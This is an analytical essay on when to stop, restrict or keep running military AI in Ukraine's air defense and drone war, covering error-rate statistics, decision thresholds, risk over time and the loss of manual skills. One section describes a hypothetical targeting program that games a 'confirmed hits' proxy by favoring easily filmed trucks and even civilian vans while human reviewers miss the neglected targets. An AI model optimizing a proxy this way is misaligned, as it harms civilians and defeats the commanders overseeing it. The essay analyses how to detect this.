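Counting mistakes works much better for detecting high error rates. A system that erred 5% of the time would make about 20 mistakes in 400, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than one in 100,000. So the minister can be confident that the system is not that bad. But a doubling from 0.5% to 1% still matters. If one program directed all of Ukraine's roughly 8,000 monthly interceptions, that doubling would mean about 40 more wrongful engagements a month.

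To separate the two rates properly, statisticians would usually want a test that condemns a sound system at most 5% of the time (the significance level) and catches a faulty one at least 80% of the time (the power). For a one-sided test, the standard approximation for the number of engagements is:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / (0.01 − 0.005)]² ≈ 1,600

A sound system would make about 8 mistakes in 1,600 engagements, and a faulty one would make about 16. Even after that many engagements, one in five faulty systems would pass.

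The time it takes to accumulate 1,600 engagements depends on the incoming weapon. At October's rate, Ukraine intercepts that many drones and missiles in about six days. Software that handles only ballistic missiles would need more than two years at the rate of November 2025, when 58 were counted, even if the defenders engaged every one.

The calculation also assumes that investigators find every wrongful engagement. If they find only half, a faulty system with a true rate of 1% will have a recorded rate of 0.5%, the same as a sound system with perfect records. If the engineers knew that half were being missed, they could adjust for that and collect data on about 3,200 engagements, but in practice they would probably have to guess the share missed.

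### An enemy who keeps changing

The calculation treats the error rate as fixed, but Russia keeps changing what it sends. Suppose a sound system makes 4 mistakes in its first 800 engagements, as expected. Russia then introduces a decoy that looks like a Ukrainian drone on radar, and the system makes 12 mistakes in the next 800. The total, 16 in 1,600, is what the engineers would expect from a faulty system facing an unchanged enemy. If Russia instead stopped using a confusing type of drone, a system that had just become faulty could have the same error rate as the month before.

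The formula also requires mistakes to be independent of each other, and in war they are not. One night of clever jamming could cause five mistakes, which would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

A split trial, with half the units on an older version that the army trusts, would avoid much of this problem. But the army would then have to estimate two error rates instead of comparing one with a known figure, which would take about 3,700 engagements for each version. Ukraine could collect all 7,400 in about four weeks if every interception used one of the two versions and someone checked every result, but neither happens today. Before the army had enough data, the Russians or Ukraine's programmers might have changed something again, and the army would have to restart the count after every major software update.

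A successful test would also answer only part of the minister's question. It could show that the system errs twice as often as it should, but not the cause, which could be a worn sensor, a new jammer or a misaligned model.

### A program that scores too well

Misalignment is harder to find than an ordinary fault because it doesn't have to increase the errors people count. The hypothetical interceptor program that chased slow, easy drones would look excellent because its developers judged it by a proxy, a measure that is easier to count than what the commanders want.

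Suppose a program recommends targets for attack drones. The commanders want to weaken the enemy's next assault, but that is hard to measure, so the developers reward the program for confirmed hits, meaning strikes after which a surveillance drone films a burning target. Without the program, 100 strikes produce 50 confirmed hits, 20 of them on artillery and command posts. With it, 100 strikes produce 80 confirmed hits, but only 8 are on artillery and command posts. The other 72 are on trucks parked in the open, where damage is easy to film.

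The enemy's artillery is in better shape for the assault, but the army records no wrongful engagements because every truck is a legitimate target. The hit rate has risen from 50% to 80%, so an officer who complained would be arguing against the unit's best figures to date.

The problem is worse if the analysts who watch the footage confirm only that something burned. A wrongful strike on a civilian van would then count as a hit, just as a strike on an army truck would. Further training on those results would teach the program to recommend more strikes on vans, so the confirmed-hit rate would rise along with the number of dead civilians.

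Engineers can look for this, and with narrow software they have the advantage that somebody wrote down what the training rewarded. Asking the supplier for that record takes little effort and should probably come before any statistics. If the training rewarded confirmed hits, the engineers know what to test. They can take old recordings and alter something that affects the chance of confirmation but not a target's military value, such as the position of the surveillance drone. If the recommendations shift with the drone's position, the program is favoring targets whose hits can be confirmed. Independent analysts can also review a random sample of strikes along with the targets that the program passed over, because the neglected command posts will never appear in a list of strikes.

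Neither test is conclusive. A program may prefer trucks only because its training pictures contained many trucks and few command posts, which would make it unreliable rather than misaligned. The army may also be at fault. A human unit praised for confirmed hits would probably choose the same trucks, and replacing the software would then change very little.

Motive is even harder to establish for more general AI systems that plan their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning to judge why a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Most weapon software produces no such record. A targeting model typically outputs a label such as "truck", a position and a confidence score such as 87%, which do not explain why the program selected the truck rather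 than the command post. A language model in a command system could leave more to read if the army saves it, though what the model writes may be an incomplete account of how it reached its answer.

### Restricting a system without a diagnosis

A practical officer might reply that the minister does not need to know the cause. If the software has fired at a friendly helicopter, the minister can require a person to authorize each shot, which would stop many wrong shots whether the cause was a model error, a bad database or a misaligned program. Kuwait seems to have followed similar reasoning. Its military took unspecified "joint technical measures" with the Americans after the F-15E losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, without waiting for a published finding.

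The officer is mostly right about the first night. The important questions then are which mistakes the system makes and whether a person could catch them, and the crews can often answer both before the engineers find the cause. Restricting the system is also easier to reverse than stopping it completely, so it is a reasonable choice under uncertainty.

But the same restriction does not work against every cause. A person can catch only the errors that the available information reveals. If a faulty radar shows a missile where there is a helicopter and no other sensor covers the area, the person will probably authorize the shot. Crews faced a similar problem before the second Patriot loss of 2003, when their system showed a missile that did not exist. If the cause was a crew mistake, a rule that gives the crew more to decide could make things worse.

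Human authorization is also poor protection against a program that optimizes for a proxy instead of its intended goal. Suppose the program proposes strikes on trucks but never on command posts. The person reviewing each strike confirms that the target is a truck and approves it. Each approval is correct, but the omission of the command posts does harm that the reviewer can't see. To catch it, the army would have to let people choose targets from the full list, which would defeat most of the program's purpose.

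The minister also has to decide how widely to apply the restriction. If a jammer near Odesa caused the mistake, crews in Kharkiv can carry on. If an update caused it, every unit with that update has the same fault, including units that have not yet made a mistake. As a quick check, engineers could run the Odesa recording on the Kharkiv unit's software. If the software gets it right, the cause is probably the update or settings in Odesa. If it makes the same mistake, the Kharkiv unit is vulnerable to the same inputs.

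Mistaking misalignment for ordinary error can do the most damage when the army tries to repair the system. The usual fix for an unreliable model is more training on recent combat results. If those results record confirmed hits, this training would make a misaligned program better at finding trucks. Replacing it with another company's program would not help if the new developers used the same reward.

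Someone has to decide when to lift the restriction. If engineers traced the mistake to an out-of-date IFF code, they can correct the code, test it and return the system to automatic mode the same day. If they found no cause, a month without mistakes is only weak evidence that the problem is gone. A system with an error rate of 0.5% has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 200 engagements, and one with an error rate of 1% still has a 13% chance.

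## Weighing the cost of stopping against the cost of running on

A minister whose engineers have not found the cause of a fault still has to decide before the next attack whether to shut the system down or keep it running. That means weighing how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. A crew deciding whether to fire at one unidentified track has the same problem on a smaller scale.

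### When to fire at one track

Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Firing is cheaper when

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the crew should fire when the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. They should therefore fire at a track that is 85% likely to be harmless. If 100 such tracks appear and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, firing at all of them causes 85 false alarms, or 85 units of harm. Holding fire lets 15 hostile objects through, which does 135 units of harm.

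Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F gives the firing rule.

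The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold for acting how they weigh the two kinds of error. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. By the same reasoning, a commander who demands 99% certainty before firing is treating a false alarm as 99 times worse than a miss. That may be right if the track could be an airliner, but it would be hard to justify if the only alternative to a drone were a large bird.

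The classic rule applies when a doctor cannot get more diagnostic information. A crew that can wait ten seconds for an IFF reply has a third option, which is often better than firing or letting the track go.

Signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on ambiguous signals, also accounts for how common hostile objects are. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe an observer who sets a criterion and treats everything beyond it as a target. The best criterion depends on how similar targets and harmless objects look, how common each is, and the payoffs of right and wrong decisions. Moving the criterion can reduce misses only by increasing false alarms. Reducing both requires a better sensor or better software.

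If letting a hostile object through is nine times as bad as shooting down a harmless one, the crew should fire when the odds that a track is hostile exceed 1 to 9. In a mass attack where 90% of unidentified tracks are hostile, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the crew should hold fire only if the evidence favors a harmless object by more than 81 to 1. In a quiet week when 1% are hostile, the crew should fire only if the evidence favors a hostile object by more than 11 to 1. Software tuned during the mass attack would therefore shoot at far too many harmless objects in the quiet week, even though nothing in it had broken.

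A low error rate per track can still add up to many errors. Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had millions of potential interactions with friendly aircraft, so with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide in each, they could have shot down hundreds. Policymakers might think a weapon with that error rate fairly safe, as Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

### The whole system on one night

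The minister has to consider every shot the system might take, as well as the damage if it stays off. All the numbers in this example are invented. One unit is the average damage from one leaker, an incoming weapon that gets past the defenses.

| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Drones launched in a night | 200 |
| Share stopped with the system on | 85% |
| Share stopped with the system off | 60% |
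| Cost of each leaker | 1 unit |
| Friendly losses caused by running the system | 2 units a night |
| Cost of a disaster caused by the system | 10,000 units |

Each night, 30 drones get through with the system on and 80 with it off. Stopping therefore adds 50 units of harm from the extra drones and avoids 2 units of friendly losses, a net increase of 48 units a night. The expected harm from a disaster if the system keeps running is 10,000 units times the nightly chance of one. Running on does less expected harm than stopping unless that chance exceeds 48/10,000, which is 0.48%, or about 1 in 208.

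Scharre writes that an autonomous weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that all weapons of its type could have the same flaw. He follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who recommends comparing a complex system's potential for catastrophe with the cost of the alternative.

The US Army had to weigh these costs with Patriot. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) credit Patriot's automatic mode with successfully engaging ballistic missiles in both wars against Iraq. They call the number of friendly-fire engagements "unacceptable", but still see no alternative to automation. Both judgments can hold if going without automation would have been worse, but they do not calculate whether it would have been.

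### Adding a restricted mode

A comparison between running on and a full stop leaves out restriction, which changes the answer. Suppose that in semi-automatic mode the defenders stop 75% of the drones and friendly losses fall to 1 unit. Suppose also that a disaster costs only 1,000 units, because the crew notices the first wrong shots and withholds approval for the rest. The expected total costs per night are then:

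| Nightly chance of disaster | Running on | Semi-automatic mode | Full stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | **42** | 52 | 80 |
| 0.48% | 80 | **56** | 80 |
| 1% | 132 | **61** | 80 |
| 5% | 532 | 101 | **80** |

Leaving the system running causes the smallest loss below about 0.21%, and a full stop does so only above 2.9%. A minister who considered only those two options would stop the system at 0.48%, even though restricting it would cause a much smaller loss.

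Most of this advantage comes from the assumption that a person limits the disaster. Scharre compares the person who authorizes each shot to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which keeps one failure from setting off many others. But if every crew sees the same false missile, the disaster could cause a loss of nearly 10,000 units in either mode, and restriction would only let more drones through.

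The time it takes to stop the weapon also matters. Scharre notes that a crew on board a ship or at a base can physically disable its weapon. A crew supervising remotely has to stop it through software, and a hacker who has taken over the weapon may have blocked that command.

### Stopping in a lull

If only 10 drones come, 1.5 get through on average with the system on and 4 with it off. Stopping adds 2.5 units of damage from the extra drones but avoids 2 units of friendly losses, for a net loss of half a unit. Keeping the system on is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. That threshold is about a hundredth of the one for 200 drones, and the minister can stop the system for the night with almost no net loss.

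Much of this drop depends on assuming that friendly losses stay at 2 units in a lull. They might, if they depend on how many friendly aircraft are flying. But if most wrong shots happen in the confusion of a mass attack, friendly losses would fall with the number of drones, and so might the chance of disaster. If both fell in proportion, a system worth running against 200 drones would also be worth running against 10. A lull would still be the best time for a short shutdown, since the state would lose 2.4 units from a night without the system instead of 48.

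### Thirty nights of small risks

If a minister accepts a 0.48% chance of disaster each night, the total chance is 1 − 0.9952³⁰, or about 13%, after 30 nights and reaches 50% after 144. Because the minister decides about one night at a time, nobody has to decide whether to accept the total risk.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the system also prevents a net 48 units of damage each night, or 1,440 over the month, which balances the expected damage from a disaster. But many people who would accept a 0.48% risk of disaster tonight would refuse a 13% risk over the month. If the minister is one of them, 10,000 units was probably too low a figure for the damage a disaster would do. The minister could check this by considering both the nightly and the monthly risk before relying on the answer.

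Deciding night by night also makes it easy to overlook repairs. Suppose each night of running on carries a 0.3% chance of disaster, for an expected cost of 30 units. Stopping costs 48, so a minister who compares only tonight's costs will run on every night. Over 90 nights, the expected cost of disaster adds up to 2,700 units. If a three-night shutdown let engineers find and remove the fault, it would cost 144 units and save about 2,550. Even a 5% chance of finding the fault would justify the shutdown.

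Timing the repair for a lull can reduce losses more. Each night of waiting adds 30 units of expected loss from a disaster, but three quiet nights without the system add only 1.5 units in total. If the repair is sure to work, waiting up to four nights for a lull is better than shutting the system down immediately. A minister who expects the bombardment to continue for weeks should shut it down now.

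### An enemy who learns of the stand-down

The comparison so far has used a fixed number of drones, but the Russians choose how many to launch. A lull may mean they are saving drones for a large attack. If they learned the system was off, they could bring forward a 200-drone attack planned for the following week and get 80 drones through instead of 30.

Even a small chance of discovery greatly raises the expected loss from a quiet night off. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy finds out and moves such an attack into the gap, the expected loss rises from half a unit to about 5 units, and the threshold for running on rises from 0.005% to about 0.05%.

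The enemy might learn that the system is off from an intercepted call, a spy or a public argument between politicians. It could also count the drones that get through. With the system on, about 30 of 200 would get through, usually give or take about five. If 80 did, the change would be obvious to an enemy who could see the damage. Four out of ten on a quiet night would be much weaker evidence, because at least that many would get through on about one such night in twenty even with the system on.

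Defenders can make the gap harder to exploit by keeping it short, since an enemy needs time to prepare a large attack, or by standing down one region at a time. They can also leave the radars transmitting so that enemy receivers detect no change. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, a stand-down of one night may be too short to find the fault, and standing down one region at a time leaves the same fault active in the others.

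An enemy can also exploit a system that is left running. Scharre lists hacking and deliberate manipulation of a weapon's behavior among the possible causes of mass fratricide. An enemy who had found a way to do either might save it for a major offensive, so months without a disaster would be poor evidence that the next month would be safe.

The enemy might also try to provoke a stand-down. If the Russians knew that three wrong shots in a week would make Ukraine switch off its system, they could try to induce those errors with decoys. This might take fewer resources than destroying the system's radars. A government should therefore keep its threshold secret and check whether the enemy caused a cluster of errors.

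### A probability nobody knows

The chance of disaster is the least reliable number in the calculation. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The loss of another shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger suggests that the engineers were closer.

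In the example, the threshold of 1 in 208 lies between the two estimates, so a minister who accepted the engineers' estimate would stop or restrict the system, while one who accepted the managers' would keep it running. A better formula would not resolve this disagreement, but the minister can at least ask the engineers directly instead of relying on their managers' summary.

A state can learn little from experience about a risk this small. It would need about 625 nights without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that the nightly chance of one is below 0.48%, and 164 years without one to conclude that the chance is below the quiet-night threshold of 0.005%.

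The minister also can't dismiss the risk just because the system is probably sound. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it carries no risk and a 5% chance that it has a fault that creates a 10% chance of disaster each night. The average nightly risk is then 0.5%, slightly above the threshold for stopping. But each safe night is evidence against a fault, and after ten of them the chance that the system is faulty falls to about 2%. Over 30 nights the total chance of disaster is just under 5%, compared with 14% if every night carried an independent 0.5% risk. The 13% calculated earlier is therefore too high if the main doubt is whether the system has a fault at all.

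### Who estimates the benefit

The benefit of keeping a system running is also an estimate, often made by people who built or run it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army first reported that Patriot had succeeded 96% of the time. It lowered the figure to 69% within two months and to 59% the next year. Officers deciding in March 1991 whether they could do without Patriot would have used the 96% figure.

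Manufacturers' figures have similar problems. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a Lockheed Martin missile defense system that hit 12 of 12 targets in tests between 2007 and 2015. This record was presented as a "100% success rate" in talks with foreign buyers, though POGO argues that such systems have struggled in combat. Twelve hits in a row are also too few to rule out a failure rate of about 20%.

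In the example, suppose the operators claim the system stops 85% of the drones, but the real figure is 70%. The loss from stopping is then only 18 units a night, and the threshold falls from 0.48% to 0.18%. The 60% estimate for a defense without the system may be even less reliable, because nobody observes that defense while the system is on. An operator who wants to keep the system can also lower this estimate without falsifying any record.

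Some people also have reason to understate the benefit, such as a commander who resents the software or an office that makes a rival product. The best remedy is probably to measure both rates by switching the system off in a few randomly chosen sectors on quiet nights. A minister without time for this should repeat the calculation with a lower estimate of the benefit and see whether the decision changes.

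### Harm to civilians and other states

The 10,000 units should include harm to everyone, but a government may count mainly the harm to itself. If a disaster did 2,000 units of harm to the country and 8,000 to foreigners, a minister who ignored the foreigners would keep the system running until the nightly chance of disaster reached 2.4%. At that rate, the chance of a disaster over 30 nights is 52%. Most of the harm would fall on people with no say in the decision, who might be passengers on a foreign airliner or citizens of a neighboring state. Scharre also warns of unintended escalation, which could draw other states into a war.

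Outsiders have little formal protection against this. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that states were still negotiating at the United Nations and had not agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ordinary laws of war apply, but they don't specify what chance of a software disaster is too high.

Stopping also harms civilians, since many of the 50 extra leakers would hit homes and power stations. The victims would mostly be the minister's own citizens. If the government consults only its citizens, it will hear much more about the danger of stopping than about that of running on. They may be right about what is best for them, but an independent estimate of the harm to outsiders would help the minister see what they leave out.

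Leaders may also discount harm that would come after they leave office. If the risk of disaster is 0.1% each night, the cumulative chance is about 16% over six months, roughly Fedorov's term as defense minister, and 67% over three years. A minister who expects to serve six months and cares mainly about that period will ignore most of the risk, but the damage from stopping would be in the news the next morning.

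There is some evidence for the opposite bias. People tend to give very small stated probabilities too much weight, according to research that Lynn and colleagues summarize, so a minister who reads "0.1% chance of catastrophe" in a briefing might be too cautious. But a minister often gets no number, only months without a catastrophe, so research on stated probabilities may be a poor guide here.

### The argument over wartime risk

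In January 2026, Hegseth ordered American officials to take more risk with AI. In his strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, he told them to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define "imperfect alignment" or estimate either risk.

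In the invented example, officials who treated a 10-drone night like a 200-drone night would accept almost 100 times as much risk of disaster as the prevented damage could justify. Hegseth could reply that a military has to field and improve its systems before the heavy attack comes. That is a real benefit, and a calculation for one night leaves it out. It is a good reason to experiment quickly in peacetime, but a weaker reason to keep a suspect weapon in automatic mode when few drones are coming.

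Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that Hegseth's memo measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by reliability or performance. The criticism is mostly fair, since the memo requires monthly reports on deployment speed. But Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include performance. The more specific danger is that future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and impact, which gives the office running a system a reason to exaggerate both.

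Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But testing is one of the few ways to estimate the chance of disaster, which a state needs to know to judge whether running on is worth the risk. Another part of the memo would make standing down easier, because it requires AI systems to have replaceable parts that outside companies can integrate without the main contractor's help.

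The wider disagreement is partly about what would happen to a country that fell behind. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that adopting an imperfect strategy now was better than waiting for a perfect one. Both teams thought faster development was crucial, but they disagreed about whether moving rapidly would protect the country or lead to escalation. Ukraine's case for speed is much stronger than America's because Ukraine is already under attack.

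The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues more narrowly that, in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised air defense system fire in fractions of a second. The article gives no casualty figures, but the argument is plausible for very fast targets. For slower, high-stakes decisions, the article recommends keeping people in control. It also suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign that people have stopped checking.

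Some people who want tighter limits make exceptions for air defense. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require a minimum time for a human decision, but it would exclude time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule. Scharre also considers the value of supervised automatic defenses clear, and notes that at least 30 countries had them by 2016. He is much more doubtful about weapons that nobody can supervise. He argues that failures are inevitable over a long enough period of use, so the military need for autonomous weapons must be quite high to justify the risk.

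CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from an American research organization, was more reassuring. It found that common fears about military AI involved little real risk of civilian casualties or fratricide, partly because they did not match the technology of the time. That argument is much weaker now that AI guides interceptors and turrets. CNA also argued that critics overlook the larger process through which militaries use force. This is still a good point where that process works, but a minister has to check whether it does when hundreds of drones arrive in a night.

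CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that organizations can rely too heavily on AI in extreme situations, when their tolerance for risk is high. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use an AI system. A government could similarly agree, before a crisis, on the level of risk at which it would restrict a system and the level at which it would stop one. The minister could still depart from the plan, but would have to explain to colleagues what had changed since they agreed on it.

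## Whether people could take the work back

A plan to stop a system at an agreed level of risk is useful only if something else can do the system's work. The invented example assumed that defenders would still stop 60% of the drones without the system, but a real defense might do much worse. The army may have too few people, or its people may have lost the skill because software has done the job for years. Some jobs must be done faster than any person could manage.

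Training can restore a lost skill, probably in a few months for a drone pilot and several years for a Patriot crew. It helps with a shortage of people only if there are recruits to train, and it doesn't lengthen the time a crew has to respond to an incoming missile.

### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

In October, the deputy commander of the Da Vinci Wolves, a battalion in the Pokrovsk area, said his unit was at about half strength and its sector had doubled in size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026). If both figures are right, the battalion's soldiers are spread about four times as thinly as they would have been at full strength in the old sector.

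Other units are in a similar position. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that frontline units often had 50% to 60% of their authorized soldiers, and some had as few as 30%. Fedorov said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading service.

Figures for drone crews are harder to find. The closest is from April, when the Defense Ministry wanted to recruit 15,000 more people for its drone units, according to Airforce Technology's *Ukraine wants 15,000 recruits to help create drone ‘kill zone’*. The jobs include intelligence analysts and camouflage specialists, so the target does not show how many pilots the units lack.

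Taras Chmut, a military analyst who heads a charity that supplies the army, thinks the main problem is how Ukraine manages its soldiers. The Los Angeles Times reports that the armed forces have about 1 million people, with only a small fraction at the front. If Chmut is right, a minister who needed people to replace software could move some from other posts. But the deputy commander also said that specialists who can operate complex equipment are scarce, so clerks moved to drone units could not simply take over as pilots.

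Machines already fill part of the gap. Ground robots ran over 7,000 missions in January, most of them supply tasks that soldiers used to do under fire, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) reports that the number of supply and evacuation missions had reached 16,676 by June. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to contract 25,000 more robots in the first half of the year.

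Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. This figure is a forecast, and Biletskyi is an enthusiastic user of the robots. His corps also claims that one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* notes that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times, and argues that drones can't replace infantry.

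Remote drivers could probably operate most of these robots without AI. The staffing problem is worse where software lets one person supervise several drones. The Da Vinci Wolves, the same understrength battalion, were among the first to use such software regularly for cargo drones. Their deliveries doubled within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), though the ministry does not say whether they also received more drones.

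### One pilot for each drone

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, saves manpower by having one pilot run a raid by five bombers. One pilot can do this when software flies most of the route. In the cargo system, for example, the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control only for the final minutes.

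Suppose a flight lasts 30 minutes and the pilot has to steer for the last six minutes. He can run five drones if they arrive one after another. With the software off, he has to steer each drone for all 30 minutes, so he can fly only one.

Suppose a unit keeps 50 such drones in the air day and night. It works three shifts, has one spare person for every four on the roster, and needs two people on the ground for each drone.

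| | One pilot for five drones | One pilot for each drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots on duty | 10 | 50 |
| Pilots for three shifts, with spares | 38 | 188 |
| Ground crew for three shifts, with spares | 375 | 375 |
| Total staff | 413 | 563 |

The unit needs five times as many pilots but only about 36% more staff. The percentage increase would be smaller with larger ground crews. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. With one pilot and five others per drone, total staff would rise by about 15%.

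But pilots are the hardest of these people to replace. If the unit could not find the extra 150, its ten pilots on duty would keep ten drones in the air instead of 50.

Interceptor drones don't have this problem yet, because one pilot usually flies one interceptor. Several Ukrainian companies are working on group control. But a representative of Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, said the algorithms for true swarms were not yet effective enough for real combat, according to ITnews.

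Remote control could reduce the shortage. Pakhnyuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* that pilots in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad can fly interceptors hundreds of kilometers away, and that more than ten manufacturers have added the feature. If two cities each need 20 pilots in their worst hour, but those hours rarely coincide, 25 remote pilots might be enough for both. However, the cities would depend more on the communications link, and losing it would leave both without pilots.

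Training 150 new pilots would take months. Yurii Feniks, who built the training program at Lasar's Group, told LB.ua that instructors spend a month in Kyiv preparing a group and then two months with it at the front. That suggests a recruit needs about three months before working without an instructor. With ten recruits per group, the unit would need 15 instructors for those three months. Feniks picks instructors from combat pilots who can teach, so training more recruits takes good pilots away from normal missions. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) makes the same point about American drone units.

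### How skill fades

People who already have the skill can lose it. In their review of automation research, Hawley and colleagues explain that operators of an automatic system get little practice in manual mode and may perform badly when they have to use it. Operators also lose track of what is happening while the system runs automatically. Even highly motivated people find it hard to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

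The problem gets worse as staff are replaced. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1987 that automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would never have learned it. An army could therefore have a good fallback for the first few years after automating a job and almost none ten years later, even with the same number of people.

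Experiments suggest that some skills fade much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments.

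If air defense is similar, a gunner who has relied on software for a year may still aim well without it, but an officer may struggle to sort out 50 tracks. An army that checked only whether its crews could still operate the controls would then overestimate how well they could fight without the software.

Skills may also begin to decline within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain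 some of the drop.

New users may fail to learn the skill at all. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, some of whom used a chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

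None of the people in these studies were under attack, and soldiers who expect to need a skill soon may work harder to keep it. Still, the studies suggest that teaching recruits the manual method before giving them the software would be a simple precaution.

Ukraine's interceptor pilots were still making nearly all their interceptions by hand in June, so a minister who switched off the targeting software soon would have pilots with recent practice. That advantage will shrink as more pilots train with AI from the start.

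### What Hawley found in Patriot crews

Hawley's work on Patriot shows how soldiers can operate a weapon system while having little control over what it does. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army assumed the automation was reliable, so it staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." The crew can stop or approve a shot but does not know enough to tell when the screen is wrong, so it does what the software recommends.

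A minister who restricts a system instead of stopping it relies on the crew to notice wrong shots. With crews like those Hawley describes, semi-automatic mode would slow the defense and prevent few mistakes.

A short course would not fix this. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that people need several years of full-time work just to become competent in jobs of this kind, and that the Army often moved them before then. Crews who arrived at an advanced training facility frequently needed remedial lessons first. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, similarly found from a trial of Patriot that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

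Hawley's team tried having experienced operators coach soldiers from an operational unit through exercises designed to build judgment, instead of the usual fixed drills. He reports positive results but gives no scores. The Army then let units buy more training equipment but did little to change how they taught. In 2017, Hawley wrote that crews in tests of new software still made the kinds of errors that led to the 2003 shootdowns, particularly when events did not follow the script.

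He was arguing for training reform, and much of his evidence is his own observation, so an independent measurement would help. Ukraine's Patriot crews are also probably better than the ones he studied. They shot down 20 missiles on ballistic trajectories in November 2025 alone, while American units had 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. But experience with missiles does not necessarily teach a crew to recognize a friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified.

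### Missiles that leave no time

More people can handle more targets at once, but they can't give anyone more time for a single target. Suppose a radar begins tracking a ballistic missile 100 kilometers away, approaching at 2 kilometers per second. These and the following numbers are only illustrative:

1. The missile will hit in 50 seconds.
2. The defenders want to destroy it at least 20 kilometers away, a point it reaches after 40 seconds.
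3. An interceptor averaging 1 kilometer per second needs 20 seconds to get there, so it has to launch within 20 seconds of the first track.
4. If the software takes five seconds to work out the missile's path, a person has 15 seconds left.

In 15 seconds, an officer could press a button to approve the shot, but could not calculate the intercept point by hand and would have little chance to check the track with another radar crew.

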